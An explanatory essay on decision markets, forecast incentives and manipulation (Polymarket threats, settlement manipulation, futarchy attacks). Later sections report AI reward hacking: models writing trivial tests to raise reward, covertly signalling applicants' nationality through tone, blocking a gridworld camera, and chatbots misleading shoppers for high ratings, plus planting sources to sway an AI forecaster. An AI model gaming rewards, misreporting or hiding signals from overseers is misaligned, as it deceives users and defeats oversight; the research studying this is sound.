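A decision-maker can avoid choosing at random by asking for a recommendation instead of forecasts. If the company gives one adviser 1% of the profit from whichever energy project it chooses, she earns the most on average by recommending the more profitable one, so she has no reason to recommend a project just because its failure is easy to predict. The 2014 paper by Chen and colleagues shows that payments can make an adviser reveal the best option under a wide range of goals, including maximizing expected value.

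But the company learns only which option the adviser prefers, not how likely either is to succeed. And it can't combine what several advisers know, so if two with different information disagree, it has to decide which to believe. For preschool, the adviser's share would also have to depend on how the children are doing at thirty, so she would wait 25 years to be paid.

### Predicting a proxy instead

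Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, keep several forecasters but change what they predict. The decision-maker starts with private evidence about one of the options, such as the result of a small trial. Forecasters predict this evidence, and she scores them against it. Their scores no longer depend on her choice, so she can always choose the best option.

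Suppose the trial gives a positive result two-thirds of the time if an option would succeed and one-third of the time if it would fail. A forecaster who thinks the option has a chance q of succeeding should expect a positive result with probability

r = (2/3)q + (1/3)(1 − q) = (1 + q)/3.

For option A, which has a 60% chance of success, the forecaster predicts a positive result with 53% probability. For option B, which has a 10% chance, she predicts 37%. The decision-maker can convert each prediction r back into a chance of success q using q = 3r − 1, combine these chances with their own evidence and choose A. Saying that A has only a 5% chance of success would worsen the forecaster's expected score, whichever option is chosen.

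The forecaster has less incentive to be honest, though. Because r moves by only a third as much as q, the Brier penalty for a given misstatement is a ninth of what it would be if the forecaster predicted the actual outcome. A noisier trial would reduce the penalty further. The decision-maker could compensate by paying more per point, without needing the huge, rare payments that random selection requires.

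Proxy forecasting is attractive for delayed outcomes because forecasters can be paid as soon as the decision-maker reveals her evidence. But it brings back the weakness of surrogates, which can miss effects on the final outcome. If the preschool trial measured test scores, forecasters would earn nothing for knowing that the programme keeps teenagers out of prison. The forecasts can help the decision-maker judge how likely the evidence is, but she still has to know how that evidence relates to the children's lives at thirty.

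The method also requires the forecasters' information to be independent of the decision-maker's evidence, apart from what both reveal about the outcome. Otherwise the forecasters may predict her measurement errors. She has to keep her evidence secret until everyone has reported. If she has no evidence, Wang and Pfeiffer suggest recruiting an adviser who supplies some in return for a share of the result, or obtaining it from two people through peer prediction. Neither approach works if the people supplying the evidence collude with the forecasters.

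Wang and Pfeiffer tested the basic version in a simulation with three computer programs as forecasters, another program as the decision-maker and two options. Each program's evidence was right two-thirds of the time. After about five million rounds, the decision-maker chose as well as a statistical model that had all the evidence. This shows that the incentives can work when programs learn by trial and error. The result isn't much help to governments, because they don't have millions of similar decisions to learn from. Wang and Pfeiffer leave tests with people to future work.

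### Forecasters who care which option wins

So far, we have assumed that forecasters care about the decision only because it affects their scores. But a construction firm that would earn $1 million from a preschool bill may be willing to lose a few hundred dollars on a bad forecast that helps the bill pass. Dividing scores by each option's chance of being selected doesn't remove that incentive.

*Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (Monroe and Waggoner, 2024) proposes a system for groups whose members both forecast and vote. Members first forecast how each project would affect people outside the group. They then buy votes for projects, at a cost that rises with the square of the number of votes. A random draw picks the winner, favouring projects with more support and also taking the outside effects into account. Because every project has some chance of winning, the system can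 divide the forecasting rewards by these chances, as Chen and colleagues do. Members then can't increase their expected forecasting rewards by voting for particular projects.

Members may distort a forecast to get their favourite project, so the system makes the forecasting stakes large compared with any one person's interest. For two projects, Monroe and Waggoner prove that the share of possible welfare lost shrinks at least as fast as T^(−2/5), where T is total welfare divided by the largest interest of any single member. If T grows 32-fold, this limit on the loss falls to a quarter of its previous value. The result is reassuring for a large city in which nobody has much at stake, but it gives little protection if one contractor stands to gain a large part of the total benefit.

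### When the forecaster is an unpaid AI

An AI system that only answers questions has no bets to win and gains nothing by recommending an option that is easy to predict. A city can ask it directly for P(Y | do(X)) under each option, without having to work out how to pay for forecasts about options it doesn't choose, which can't be checked. If the city asks a few minutes before the vote, after giving the system everything the council has read, it also avoids much of the price, information, decision problem, though the system won't know the council members' private reasons unless they write them down.

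But an AI may still answer the wrong question, as Claude Opus 5 did when it took a sudden pause imposed by Congress as a sign of disaster. Asking for a causal estimate may help, but if the system gives a conditional one instead, no trader has a financial incentive to correct it. The city would have to look for the mistake in the system's reasoning, for example by asking what it assumed about why the council approved the bill.

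The system's record will also omit some of its errors. Suppose the system overestimates one programme, which the city funds, and underestimates another, which the city rejects. The first programme's disappointing result will eventually count against the system, but nobody will find out that the second would have worked. If the city uses such results to correct the system, it will keep removing overestimates but leave many underestimates in place. Choosing a few programmes at random would reveal both kinds of error. An analyst would then have to give more weight to results from options that had little chance of selection, for the same reason that Chen and colleagues increase the scores for such options.

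Training can recreate these incentives even if no money changes hands. Suppose a developer trains a forecasting system on decisions that followed its own forecasts, and uses the Brier score for the chosen option as the reward. In the example with options A and B, a version of the system that understates A will score 0.09 instead of 0.24, so training will strengthen whatever led it to understate A, whether or not the system intends this. Training on events that its forecasts didn't influence, such as past elections, avoids the problem.

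Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) simulated training in which forecasts influence the choice of option, in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*. In a contextual bandit problem, a system repeatedly sees some information, picks an option and learns the result of that option only. Each program in the simulation held part of the information and learned from scores designed for decision markets, under which honest forecasts earn the best expected score.

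Random choices do no harm in a simulation, so this remedy is much more practical for training an AI than for running a government. Rare options are still a problem, because multiplying a reward by 100 in 1% of cases makes learning erratic, and a developer needs many rounds to average it out. If each round took 25 years, this kind of training would be impossible, and the developer would have to train the system on decisions with quick results and hope that it was equally honest and accurate about slow ones.

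## Manipulating the price, the record or the outcome

A construction firm that would earn $1 million from a preschool bill can afford to lose money on bets that help the bill pass. It might buy contracts in the "funded" market to raise the price the council will look at. Other people may have no interest in the bill but a lot of money on the result. They can pressure whoever publishes the figure that settles the contracts, or change the outcome it measures. The price, the record and the outcome each need a different kind of protection.

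### Pushing the price

Defenders of prediction markets usually argue that anyone who manipulates a price gives other people a chance to profit by trading against them. If the "funded" contract is worth 58 cents and the firm's buying raises the price to 62, a trader who knows its value expects to gain four cents on every contract she sells to the firm.

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, argue that a manipulator can make prices more accurate. They adapt a standard model by the economist Albert Kyle, in which a dealer sets the price after seeing the total of all orders but can't tell which orders come from informed traders. They add a trader who wants the price to reach a certain target. If other traders know roughly what the target is, they allow for it. For example, if everyone expects oil companies to push a climate market down by five points,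 everyone reads its price as five points too low. Only the unpredictable part of the manipulator's trading has an effect, and that effect is the same as random trading. Informed traders profit from random orders, so more traders have reason to do research.

A simple version of Kyle's model shows how large this effect can be. If N traders pay for research that reveals a contract's true value, the expected gain of each, before the cost of research, is

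gain = σ_v · σ_u / (√N · (N + 1)),

where σ_v is the standard deviation of the contract's value and σ_u is the standard deviation of the net orders from everyone who trades for other reasons. If σ_v is 20 cents, σ_u is 10,000 contracts and the research costs $400, two traders will do it and gain $471 each. A third would bring the gain down to $289, so she stays out. If manipulators triple σ_u, there is room for five traders, who gain $447 each. The share of the variance that the price leaves unexplained is 1/(N + 1), so it falls from a third to a sixth.

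Hanson explains the idea without equations in *Rah Price Manipulators*, a reply to the writer Matt Yglesias, who expected polluters to accept losses on a climate market if this weakened support for clean energy laws. Hanson argues that, averaged over everything a manipulator might want, the possibility of manipulation attracts informed traders and improves the price. But he says a particular purchase still raises the price if other people think the buyer may know something and can't tell how eager the buyer is to manipulate. He calls this a reasonable presumption in favour of markets, not a guarantee.

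Traders who discount a large order because it may come from a manipulator must also discount it when it comes from an honest insider, even if that insider is the only person who knows the answer. This makes it harder for manipulators to move the price, but also harder for honest insiders.

### Experiments on price manipulation

Early laboratory tests supported the optimistic view. In a 2006 experiment by Hanson, Oprea and Porter, half the traders learned one amount that an asset would not pay and the other half learned another, so together they had enough information to work out its value. Some traders earned a bonus for a higher median price. The others knew these traders would try to push the price up and allowed for it, so the manipulation failed. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues added observers who had to forecast the asset's value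 from the trading. Some traders earned more if the observers' forecasts matched a target, but their attempts to move the price didn't make the forecasts less accurate.

The manipulators in these experiments still lost money when they traded badly. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, removed that restraint. Eight traders, each with a private clue that was right two-thirds of the time, traded an asset worth either 100 or nothing, while forecasters watched and invested in one result or the other. Without manipulators, the correlation between the average price and the price that would have combined all the clues was 0.69 in one session and 0.59 in another, where traders had more cash. In most rounds of a third session, Deck and colleagues added a manipulator who knew the true value and held a third of the money. The manipulator's pay rose with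 the amount forecasters invested in the wrong result and didn't depend on the manipulator's own trading profits or losses.

The correlation fell to 0.02. Among forecasters with no previous experience, investments had a correlation of −0.51 with the truth, which is worse than guessing. The manipulators also made trading profits in almost 70% of the rounds in which they were active, although the standard defence assumes they lose money to better-informed traders.

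Deck and colleagues deliberately designed their experiment to favour the manipulators. They ran only one session of each kind, so some of the difference may come from the particular people who took part. Their design also rules out the correction in Hanson and Oprea's model, because traders couldn't buy more clues and informed outsiders couldn't join when trading became more profitable. The result therefore applies better to a market that few people have the means to study than to one that many people watch.

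The highest-earning forecasters watched the unfilled offers to buy and sell, which still contained information. Manipulators took part in 57% of trades but made only 22% of the offers. An observer could use these offers for a while, but a manipulator who knew this could start posting misleading ones too.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested markets outside the laboratory on Manifold, a website where people bet with a currency they could convert into charitable donations. In 817 markets, they chose at random whether to buy until the price rose by five percentage points, sell until it fell by five, or do nothing. This created a gap of about ten points between the markets they pushed up and those they pushed down. The gap would have vanished if other traders had fully corrected the prices.

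| Time after the trades | Remaining gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 |
| 30 days | 6.9 |
| 60 days | 5.6 |

More than half of the effect was still there after two months. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, the effect lasts because traders who disagree with the new price have limited money and dislike risk, which limits how much they trade against it, while others treat the price as evidence and change their minds to fit it. In a simulation with 11 traders, about 40% of the shock wore off when traders ignored the price in forming their beliefs, and none wore off when they fully adopted the market price as their own belief.

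The shock wore off faster in some markets than in others. After a week, 47% of it had worn off if the same question also appeared on Metaculus, which gave traders another forecast to consult, compared with 23% if it didn't. The figure was 33% in markets with more traders than the median and 17% in the rest. Recent trading made the clearest difference, with a remaining gap of 4.9 points in markets with a lot of it and 8.1 points in the others. Rasooly and Rozzi couldn't assign these features at random, so other differences between the markets may explain some of these results.

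These markets were small, with 27 traders on average, and Rasooly and Rozzi left out any that would have cost more than about $2 to move. But a follow-up in 110 markets whose currency people could exchange for dollars gave similar results. An average trade of $15.72 was enough to move a price by four points, and other traders had not fully reversed the effect after six days. Rasooly and Rozzi also excluded questions that would resolve after 2025, because very long-running questions are less typical of other platforms. They grant that such questions may be relatively easy to manipulate, and these questions matter most for delayed outcomes.

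The experiment doesn't contradict Hanson and Oprea. Traders had no reason to expect a manipulator, so nobody had done extra research in the hope of profiting from one. Rasooly and Rozzi also measured whether prices recovered, not whether markets become more accurate when manipulation is common. But even if manipulation improves prices on average, a council that reads a price on the day of a vote needs to know whether somebody has manipulated that price.

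Manipulation may also be hard to tell from confidence. Israelinfo's *«Гаарец»: кто накачивает ставки на победу Нетаньяху на Polymarket* summarises a July 2026 *Haaretz* investigation into an anonymous trader on the betting site Polymarket who held about a quarter of all bets on Benjamin Netanyahu winning the Israeli election. The trader may want voters to think that Netanyahu is ahead, or may simply expect him to win.

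Suspicion of manipulation does harm even when no manipulation occurs. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* describes an experiment in which managers used market prices to choose policies. They relied too little on the prices when manipulators were present, and suspicion alone led them to choose worse policies.

### When the price decides

The reward for manipulating a price depends on how people use the price. If the council treats it only as advice, and a higher price raises the preschool bill's chance of passing by ten percentage points, the construction firm should be willing to lose up to $100,000 to raise it. If the council must follow the price and the bill would otherwise fail, the same manipulation may be worth the full $1 million.

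Refunds also make manipulation less risky than in an ordinary market. If the firm buys in the "pass" market and the bill fails anyway, the operator returns its money. The firm pays for its overpriced contracts only if the bill it wanted passes.

People who trade against the firm are in a worse position, because they profit from the inflated price only if the bill passes. If they sell so much that the bill fails, the operator cancels their trades too, and they earn nothing for stopping it. The firm could instead sell contracts in the "fail" market and get its money back if the bill passed. But its opponents have a better incentive in that market, because anyone who buys the underpriced contracts and makes the bill fail can expect a profit.

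A market with this much power should attract more informed traders, as Hanson expects. Whether they bring enough money is hard to say in general, because it depends on how much one person gains from the decision and how many people understand it well enough to bet against that person.

### Tampering with the record

A short report by Emanuel Fabian, a war correspondent for *The Times of Israel*, came to decide a $14 million market on Polymarket. He wrote that an Iranian missile had hit open ground outside Beit Shemesh on 10 March 2026. People who had bet that Iran would not strike Israel that day needed what landed to be a fragment of an interceptor, because intercepted missiles didn't count.

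According to Protos' *Polymarket users try manipulate Israeli journalist with death threats, report*, Fabian first received polite requests for a correction. He checked with the military and stood by his report, but the messages continued. Five days after the strike, a man calling himself Haim gave him deadlines to change the report, described his family and home, and wrote that if Fabian cost the bettors $900,000, they would spend at least as much "to finish you". Someone else offered one of Fabian's colleagues a share of the winnings for persuading him. Common Dreams' *'Bone-Chilling': Gamblers ‘Vowing to Kill’ Journalist Unless He Changes Iran War Report* (2026) adds that one bettor produced a forged email in which Fabian appeared to promise a correction.

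Fabian changed nothing and went to the police. The Insider's *Израильский журналист заявил об угрозах убийством от участников Polymarket* reports that Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved and would give their details to the authorities. But Fabian worried that other journalists might accept a share of the winnings, and if one had quietly done so, there would have been no threat to report.

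Polymarket settles disputed results by a vote among people who hold tokens in a system called UMA. When Protos published its article, the market had twice resolved to "yes" and was waiting for a final decision. Because of the vote, bettors can't win just by intimidating one reporter, but the voters still need a source for the facts. Bettors who also hold the tokens can vote on their own bets.

People can tamper with a measuring instrument, even though they can't threaten it. If a contract on a city's highest temperature settles on the reading from one thermometer, a bettor may be able to win by heating that thermometer with a hair-dryer.

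Using several sources makes both kinds of tampering harder. Suppose a bettor has a 20% chance of corrupting any one source. If the contract settles on the median of five independent sources, the bettor has to corrupt at least three, and the chance of success falls to about 6%. Five newspapers that copy one report don't give this protection, because corrupting the report corrupts all five. Hanson's proposal to take the median of several agencies' welfare figures would help in the same way as independent sources if the agencies collect their own data.

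Question writers can also avoid making a large payment depend on a small detail. Millions of dollars depended on whether a missile or its interceptor had landed, because the contract paid everything or nothing. A contract that pays in proportion to welfare changes by only 0.01 of a share if agencies put welfare at 0.55 instead of 0.54. Someone with a million contracts would still have good reason to want the higher figure, but no single fact would decide the whole bet.

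Delay gives people more time to influence the record. Fabian's harassers had days, but holders of a 25-year contract could spend decades lobbying over how an agency counts employment or health. Hanson's rule that traders can't approve changes to how welfare is measured doesn't stop an ordinary official from making one.

### People who can change the outcome

Bettors can sometimes win by changing the outcome itself, even when it is recorded honestly. One Polymarket contract paid a dollar if Bitcoin's price was higher at the end of a five-minute period than at the start. Someone who held the contract could buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds to push the price above its starting level.

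In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) found signs of this on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. After the contract launched in February 2026, the net flow of orders in the last ten seconds of each period rose by about 50%. The rise was about four times as large when the bet was close to even, which is when moving the price is most likely to change the outcome. About a quarter of the price movement in these close cases reversed within ten seconds, whereas a movement caused by news about Bitcoin should have lasted.

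Dai and colleagues then looked at the tenth of periods with the most unusual late orders. A side with at least a 90% chance just before the end normally lost 1% of the time, but it lost 34% of the time when a late push went against it. They identified 821 accounts, out of about 243,000, that made $8.2 million in these periods over two months and broke even in the other periods. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the same periods.

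Dai and colleagues picked out 921 accounts for their profits, without direct evidence of what the owners intended, so some may belong to people who were just lucky. A rule change provides better evidence of manipulation. In August 2026, Polymarket began to settle the contract on Bitcoin's average price over the final 60 seconds, so pushing the price for ten seconds had only a sixth of its previous effect. The unusual late orders largely disappeared, and the remaining pushes no longer changed who won. The 921 accounts had made $7.4 million in the months before the change, but made $8,000 over an equally long period afterwards. Lucky accounts would also have earned less later, but luck doesn't explain why the late orders mostly disappeared.

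Averaging over time can also help protect delayed outcomes from manipulation. If a contract pays according to people's income in 2051, a government could raise the figure with a one-off bonus that year. If the contract used average income over five years instead, the bonus would count for a fifth as much. Broad outcomes are also harder to change than narrow ones. A head teacher can easily affect a school's results, but very few people can noticeably change a nation's welfare over twenty years.

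*On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) analyses the extreme case in which two people, Alice and Bob, control the whole outcome. Each has private information about a proposal. They may trade a contract that pays the share of "yes" votes, and then they vote on the proposal. The price starts at 50 cents, and the market pays each trader for reducing the squared error of the price.

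If Alice expects Bob to trade after her and thinks he probably favours the proposal, her best move is to raise the price to 75 cents and vote yes. Bob then raises it to a dollar and votes yes too, whatever he privately thinks. Alice earns 0.1875 and Bob earns 0.0625. She doesn't raise the price to 80 cents because Bob would then earn only 0.04 by following her, but 0.09 by moving the price back to 50 cents and voting no, which would split the vote.

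The final price is perfectly accurate, but only because Alice and Bob voted to make it so. Someone who judged the market by its record would trust it completely, although Bob's vote no longer depends on what he knows. The model assumes Bob votes honestly if he doesn't trade, and Alice trades on her honest expectation of his vote only if he is unlikely to trade. In one of the paper's examples, the chance that he stays out has to be more than 95%.

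### Bets by people with military secrets

Several recent cases suggest that people close to a decision will bet on it if they can. The Insider reports that in February 2026 Israeli authorities charged a reservist and a civilian with using secret information to bet before the June 2025 war with Iran. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli soldier arrested for placing Polymarket bets on attacks in Iran, Yemen* reports the later arrest of an air force officer. In a similar case in May, another officer claimed that "the entire Israel Air Force is involved in gambling", though he had an obvious reason to exaggerate. *Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?* (Overton and Pan, 2026) describes a large rise in bets on war about an hour before the American strikes on Iran. That timing fits a leak, but it doesn't identify the bettors or show that they had inside information.

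These bets make prices more accurate, which is the purpose of a prediction market, but they can also warn an enemy of an attack. None of these reports shows that anyone changed a military operation to win a bet, but an officer who has bet on a strike has a personal interest in it going ahead. The trader in the *Haaretz* investigation had earlier bought contracts at four cents each on a ceasefire between the United States and Iran before the end of the day. At that price, $10,000 buys 250,000 contracts, so a buyer who could make the ceasefire four percentage points more likely would raise their expected payout by $10,000.

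This creates a problem for Hanson's remedy for decision selection bias, which is to let people with the decision-maker's information trade. The people who know most about a coming decision can often influence it. Banning them from trading would remove the temptation to use that influence for profit, but it would also bring back the bias.

A compromise would be to let officials buy contracts that pay more when welfare is high but forbid them to sell. A minister who had bought such contracts would have a reason to carry out the preschool law well, whereas one who had sold them would gain if it went badly. But officials could then use their trades to report only good news, since a minister who knew that a law was failing could only decline to buy.

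### Attacks on token futarchy

Organisations that let the price of their own token decide proposals are exposed to several of these problems at once. A post on an Ethereum research forum, *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, describes five ways to pass a proposal without creating matching value for token holders. Its hypothetical examples assume that a proposal passes if the token trades at least 2% higher in the "pass" market than in the "fail" market, where it is usually worth $1.00.

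In the simplest attack, someone proposes that the organisation pay their own consulting company $1 million for useless work. Tokens are worth 98 cents if the proposal passes, so the proposer has to buy at $1.02 and overpays by four cents per token. If other people sell 10 million tokens, the proposer loses $400,000 on them and gains $1 million. The attack stops being profitable once they sell 25 million.

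Many holders who think a proposal is slightly harmful still won't sell at $1.02, because they would no longer own the token if the proposal passed, and they prefer the token to the money. Letting outsiders sell tokens they don't own would bring in more opposition, though they would also risk losing money if the proposal is better than it looks.

In the second attack, someone proposes a useful partnership that would cost them $180,000 to deliver. The organisation will pay $300,000 for it, on terms that don't strictly oblige the proposer to deliver. If the proposer does nothing, tokens are worth 99 cents, so the proposer loses three cents on each token bought to hold the price at $1.02. The proposer therefore does the work only if people betting against delivery sell so many tokens that this loss would exceed $180,000. If they sell 4 million, the loss is $120,000, and doing nothing is cheaper.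 If they sell 10 million, the loss would be $300,000, so the proposer does the work and the tokens turn out to be worth $1.02.

A proposer can also exploit decision selection bias deliberately. For example, they might propose that the organisation spend $600,000 on an advertising campaign that will be worth $1.2 million if a major exchange joins and $100,000 if it doesn't. With a 20% chance that the exchange joins, the campaign loses $280,000 on average. But if the exchange's decision will probably come out during trading, traders expect the proposal to pass mainly if the exchange joins, so they can price "pass" contracts high enough to approve it. This harms the organisation if the proposal passes before anyone knows the decision, but not if the news arrives first and the market rejects the campaign when the exchange doesn't join.

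Vagueness can protect a bad proposal too. Suppose a $750,000 deal with secret terms is worth only $150,000. A sceptic could make $26,000 by selling a million tokens at $1.02. But if she thinks there is a 40% chance that the terms are excellent, in which case she would lose $60,000, her expected result is a loss of $8,400. She therefore doesn't trade, even though she thinks the deal is probably bad.

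The last attack changes the outcome instead of the price. A company that supplies trading funds asks for $500,000 to renew a service worth $100,000, and threatens to leave if the organisation refuses. The threat lowers the token's value to 96.5 cents if the organisation refuses, compared with 99 cents if it accepts. The proposal passes, and the market prices are correct, because paying is better than refusing once the threat exists. A human board could refuse in order to discourage later threats, but an organisation that must always choose the option with the higher price can't commit to refusing.

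The post's main remedy is a group of trusted reviewers who reject vague proposals, threats and contracts that don't oblige anyone to deliver. It also recommends countering deliberate uncertainty by making some decisions at random and letting trades stand only in those cases, which Hanson also mentions. The post acknowledges that reviewers create a new danger because they could approve their own harmful proposals and block other people's proposals. MetaDAO's key-holders, who can cancel proposals, already play a similar role.

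One reader replied that a theft would lower the token's price much more than these examples assume. People who see an organisation approve one bad payment will expect more, so its token might fall by 5–10% instead of 1–2%. In the consulting example, a 5% fall would make the proposer overpay by seven cents a token, or $700,000 for 10 million tokens, and the attack would still be profitable. A 10% fall would raise that cost to $1.2 million and make the attack unprofitable. The post's author answers that the rule judges each proposal separately, so approving one needn't make the next more likely to pass. That is true, but people who see an attack work will probably try it again, as the author partly accepts.

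### AI traders and AI forecasters

Automated trading does not by itself prevent manipulation. When Rasooly and Rozzi ran their experiment on Manifold, bots that look for mispriced contracts already did much of the trading there, yet more than half of each price shock remained after two months.

Better AI systems could help by making research cheap. In the earlier example from Kyle's model, research cost $400 and only two traders could afford it. If it cost $8, as FutureSearch's forecast about the common cold did, 39 traders could afford it, and the share of the variance left unexplained would fall from a third to a fortieth. But the model assumes that each trader finds the true value and trades independently. If the 39 traders all run on the same language model and read the same misleading page, they will make the same mistake.

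AI traders may also rely too much on the price, as GPT-4.5 seemed to do on ForecastBench. A market full of such traders would resemble the simulation in which everyone adopted the market price and the shock did not fade at all. A manipulator could test trades on copies of the traders' software until they found one that the systems treated as new information.

If a city replaces the market with a single AI forecaster, there is no market price to manipulate, so the construction firm would try to influence what the forecaster reads. It could publish flattering studies of preschool, flood the web with true but one-sided stories, or invent evidence. It could also move the price of a small prediction market that the forecaster consults. Doing so on Manifold often cost less than $2.

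Unlike in trading, the firm doesn't have to bet money that its claims are true, and nobody profits from correcting them unless the city pays people to find errors. Running the system several times and averaging the answers won't help much if every run finds the same planted page.

The city can require the system to list its sources, give more weight to records that the firm can't easily alter, and compare forecasts from systems that search different material. It can also repeat the forecast, leaving out one source at a time, and have a person check any source whose removal changes the forecast substantially.

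Telling the system to distrust single documents would make it harder to manipulate, but could also make it ignore useful evidence. In the "Gulf of America" test, the most useful fact it found, about fixed map images, came from one page and moved the forecast in the right direction.

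## What happens when AI systems optimise for a forecast

The construction firm in the preschool example has to look for claims that will fool the city's forecaster. An AI system trained to earn high forecasts does much the same, whether or not anyone wants it to.

Developers already train chatbots on something close to a forecast. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a chatbot's answers, and training makes the chatbot more likely to give the kinds of answer they rate highly. Someone who rates shopping advice before buying anything is partly predicting how the purchase will turn out. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people generally judge unfinished behaviour by imagining where it will lead. Two proposals from January 2025 change how these predictions enter the training.

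### Rating advice after a simulated outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that early ratings go wrong because they rest on a prediction that the chatbot can influence. A shopper who needs a television with 8K resolution may give a high rating when told that a cheap one has it, then find out minutes later that it doesn't. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the user acts on the advice, a language model simulates what happens next, and the evaluator rates the advice only after seeing the result. The developer can keep the conversation out of the simulator's prompt so that the chatbot's exaggerations don't affect the simulated result.

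In the main experiment, a chatbot that could see the features of three products advised a simulated shopper who couldn't. The shopper's true utility was −1 for buying a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product. Satisfaction was also on a scale from −1 to 1.

| When the evaluator rated the advice | Satisfaction | True utility |
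|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a larger model simulated the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After the chatbot's own model simulated it | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots on 200 people. Straight after the conversation, people rated the chatbot trained on early ratings 3.74 out of 5 and the other 3.69. After they learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the first chatbot's score fell to 2.65 and the second's hardly changed. Of the people advised by the first chatbot, 64% regretted their decision, compared with 23% for the second.

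This is good evidence that early ratings can mislead, but the outcomes were very easy to simulate. A list of features shows whether a television has 8K resolution, and none of the outcomes required predicting something as distant as a person's life at thirty. Liang and colleagues also prove that ratings approach the ideal ones as evaluators see further ahead. The proof covers the error from stopping a simulation early, but not mistakes in the simulation itself. Stopping early can alone cause a large error if about half of the weight falls more than two decades ahead, as can happen with Hanson's welfare measure.

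If the simulator overrates one brand, training will favour recommending that brand, because the chatbot affects which product the user buys. Liang and colleagues say the chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulator's mistakes, because those mistakes don't depend on what it tells the user. This is true of the chatbot's claims about a product, but not of its recommendations.

*Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to the effects of advice on society. A language model lists events that might follow if people took the advice, then events that might follow those, with a rough likelihood and severity for each. It also describes how different groups would be affected, and the model that gave the advice then revises its answer. This improved results by more than 20% on 100 innocent-looking prompts whose answers could cause indirect harm. It also helped when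 GPT-4o-mini both wrote the answers and predicted their consequences. On the hardest of three safety benchmarks, the revised answers beat those from a debate between several models 50% of the time and lost 39% of the time. These comparisons measure the quality of the answers rather than the accuracy of the predictions, and an answer can improve even if the predicted events would never have happened.

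Rating advice after the outcome is known also rewards luck. An adviser who tells a client to bet his savings on a horse will be rated highly if the horse wins. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) points out that training on results alone doesn't account for whether a system could have anticipated them, and proposes learning from the gap between what the system predicted and what happened.

### Approval from an overseer who looks ahead

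Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows it. A system can therefore learn a plan whose early steps set up a later reward that its designers wouldn't want to give. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking. Their alternative, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, rewards each action only for

immediate reward + approval,

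where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The system can still carry out long plans, but it learns a step only if the step pays off at once or the overseer expects it to help.

Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary training with MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, so it earned more reward while its programs did worse on separate, better tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs.

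In the second experiment, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten text. In the artificial data, whether the applicant's cash flow was positive or negative matched the correct decision 70% of the time, while nationality matched it every time. After ordinary training, the model described the same finances more pessimistically for some nationalities and used the tone to decide, without mentioning nationality. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as it could without information about nationality.

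The third setting was a small grid in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and score twice. In the published results, a neural network agent given ordinary training blocked the camera 91.5% of the time. With MONA and a perfect overseer, the agent never blocked it and completed the task properly 99.9% of the time. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) later rechecked these results.

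The approval has to be based on what the overseer expects to happen, because the reward hacking returned when approval was based on results. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model decide on each rewritten application, and used that decision's score as the approval. The model being trained learned to signal the applicant's nationality to the frozen model through the tone of its writing. Farquhar and colleagues see this as a weakness of hindsight methods such as RLHS.

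They give a similar warning about using a prediction market as the overseer. Traders who want to predict a loan decision's score may notice the hidden nationality, correctly expect a high score and bid the price up. The overseer then approves the rewritten application without any explanation of why it is expected to score well. When a score rewards the wrong thing, as this one does, more accurate forecasts make it easier to exploit, so a less perceptive forecaster would have done less harm here.

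A system trained with MONA won't learn good plans that the overseer can't appreciate. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only afterwards that it was brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacking people could usually detect and correct. MONA also can't stop a single action from fooling the overseer, such as a flattering answer or a false claim about a television, which is the problem that RLHS addresses.

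A real overseer's foresight is imperfect. Farquhar and colleagues found that noisy approval could still work on the grid, and Heath then tested approval learned from examples. Two simple statistical models estimated how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour and how likely it was to lead to hacking, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second. The best version never hacked, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and notes that an agent that fails at everything has no chance to hack. It is therefore still unclear whether a learned overseer can teach a task without also giving the agent something to exploit.

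### Picking the highest forecast

A forecaster can mislead even if nothing in the plans exploits its errors. Suppose a city compares preschool plans that are all equally good, and each forecast has an independent, bell-curve error with standard deviation s. The plan with the highest forecast is the one whose forecast has the largest upward error. In the last column, s is 2 points on the city's 100-point welfare index.

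| Number of plans | Average overestimate of the top plan | If s is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5s | 3.1 points |
| 100 | 2.5s | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 3.2s | 6.5 points |

Statisticians correct for this by shrinking each forecast towards the average. If plans' true merits also follow a bell curve, with mean m and standard deviation τ, the best estimate of a plan with forecast f is

m + k(f − m), where k = τ² / (τ² + s²).

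With m = 58, τ = 1 and s = 2, k is 0.2, so a forecast of 65 becomes 59.4. The correction removes the average overestimate no matter how many plans the city considers, as long as the errors are independent of the plans' merits.

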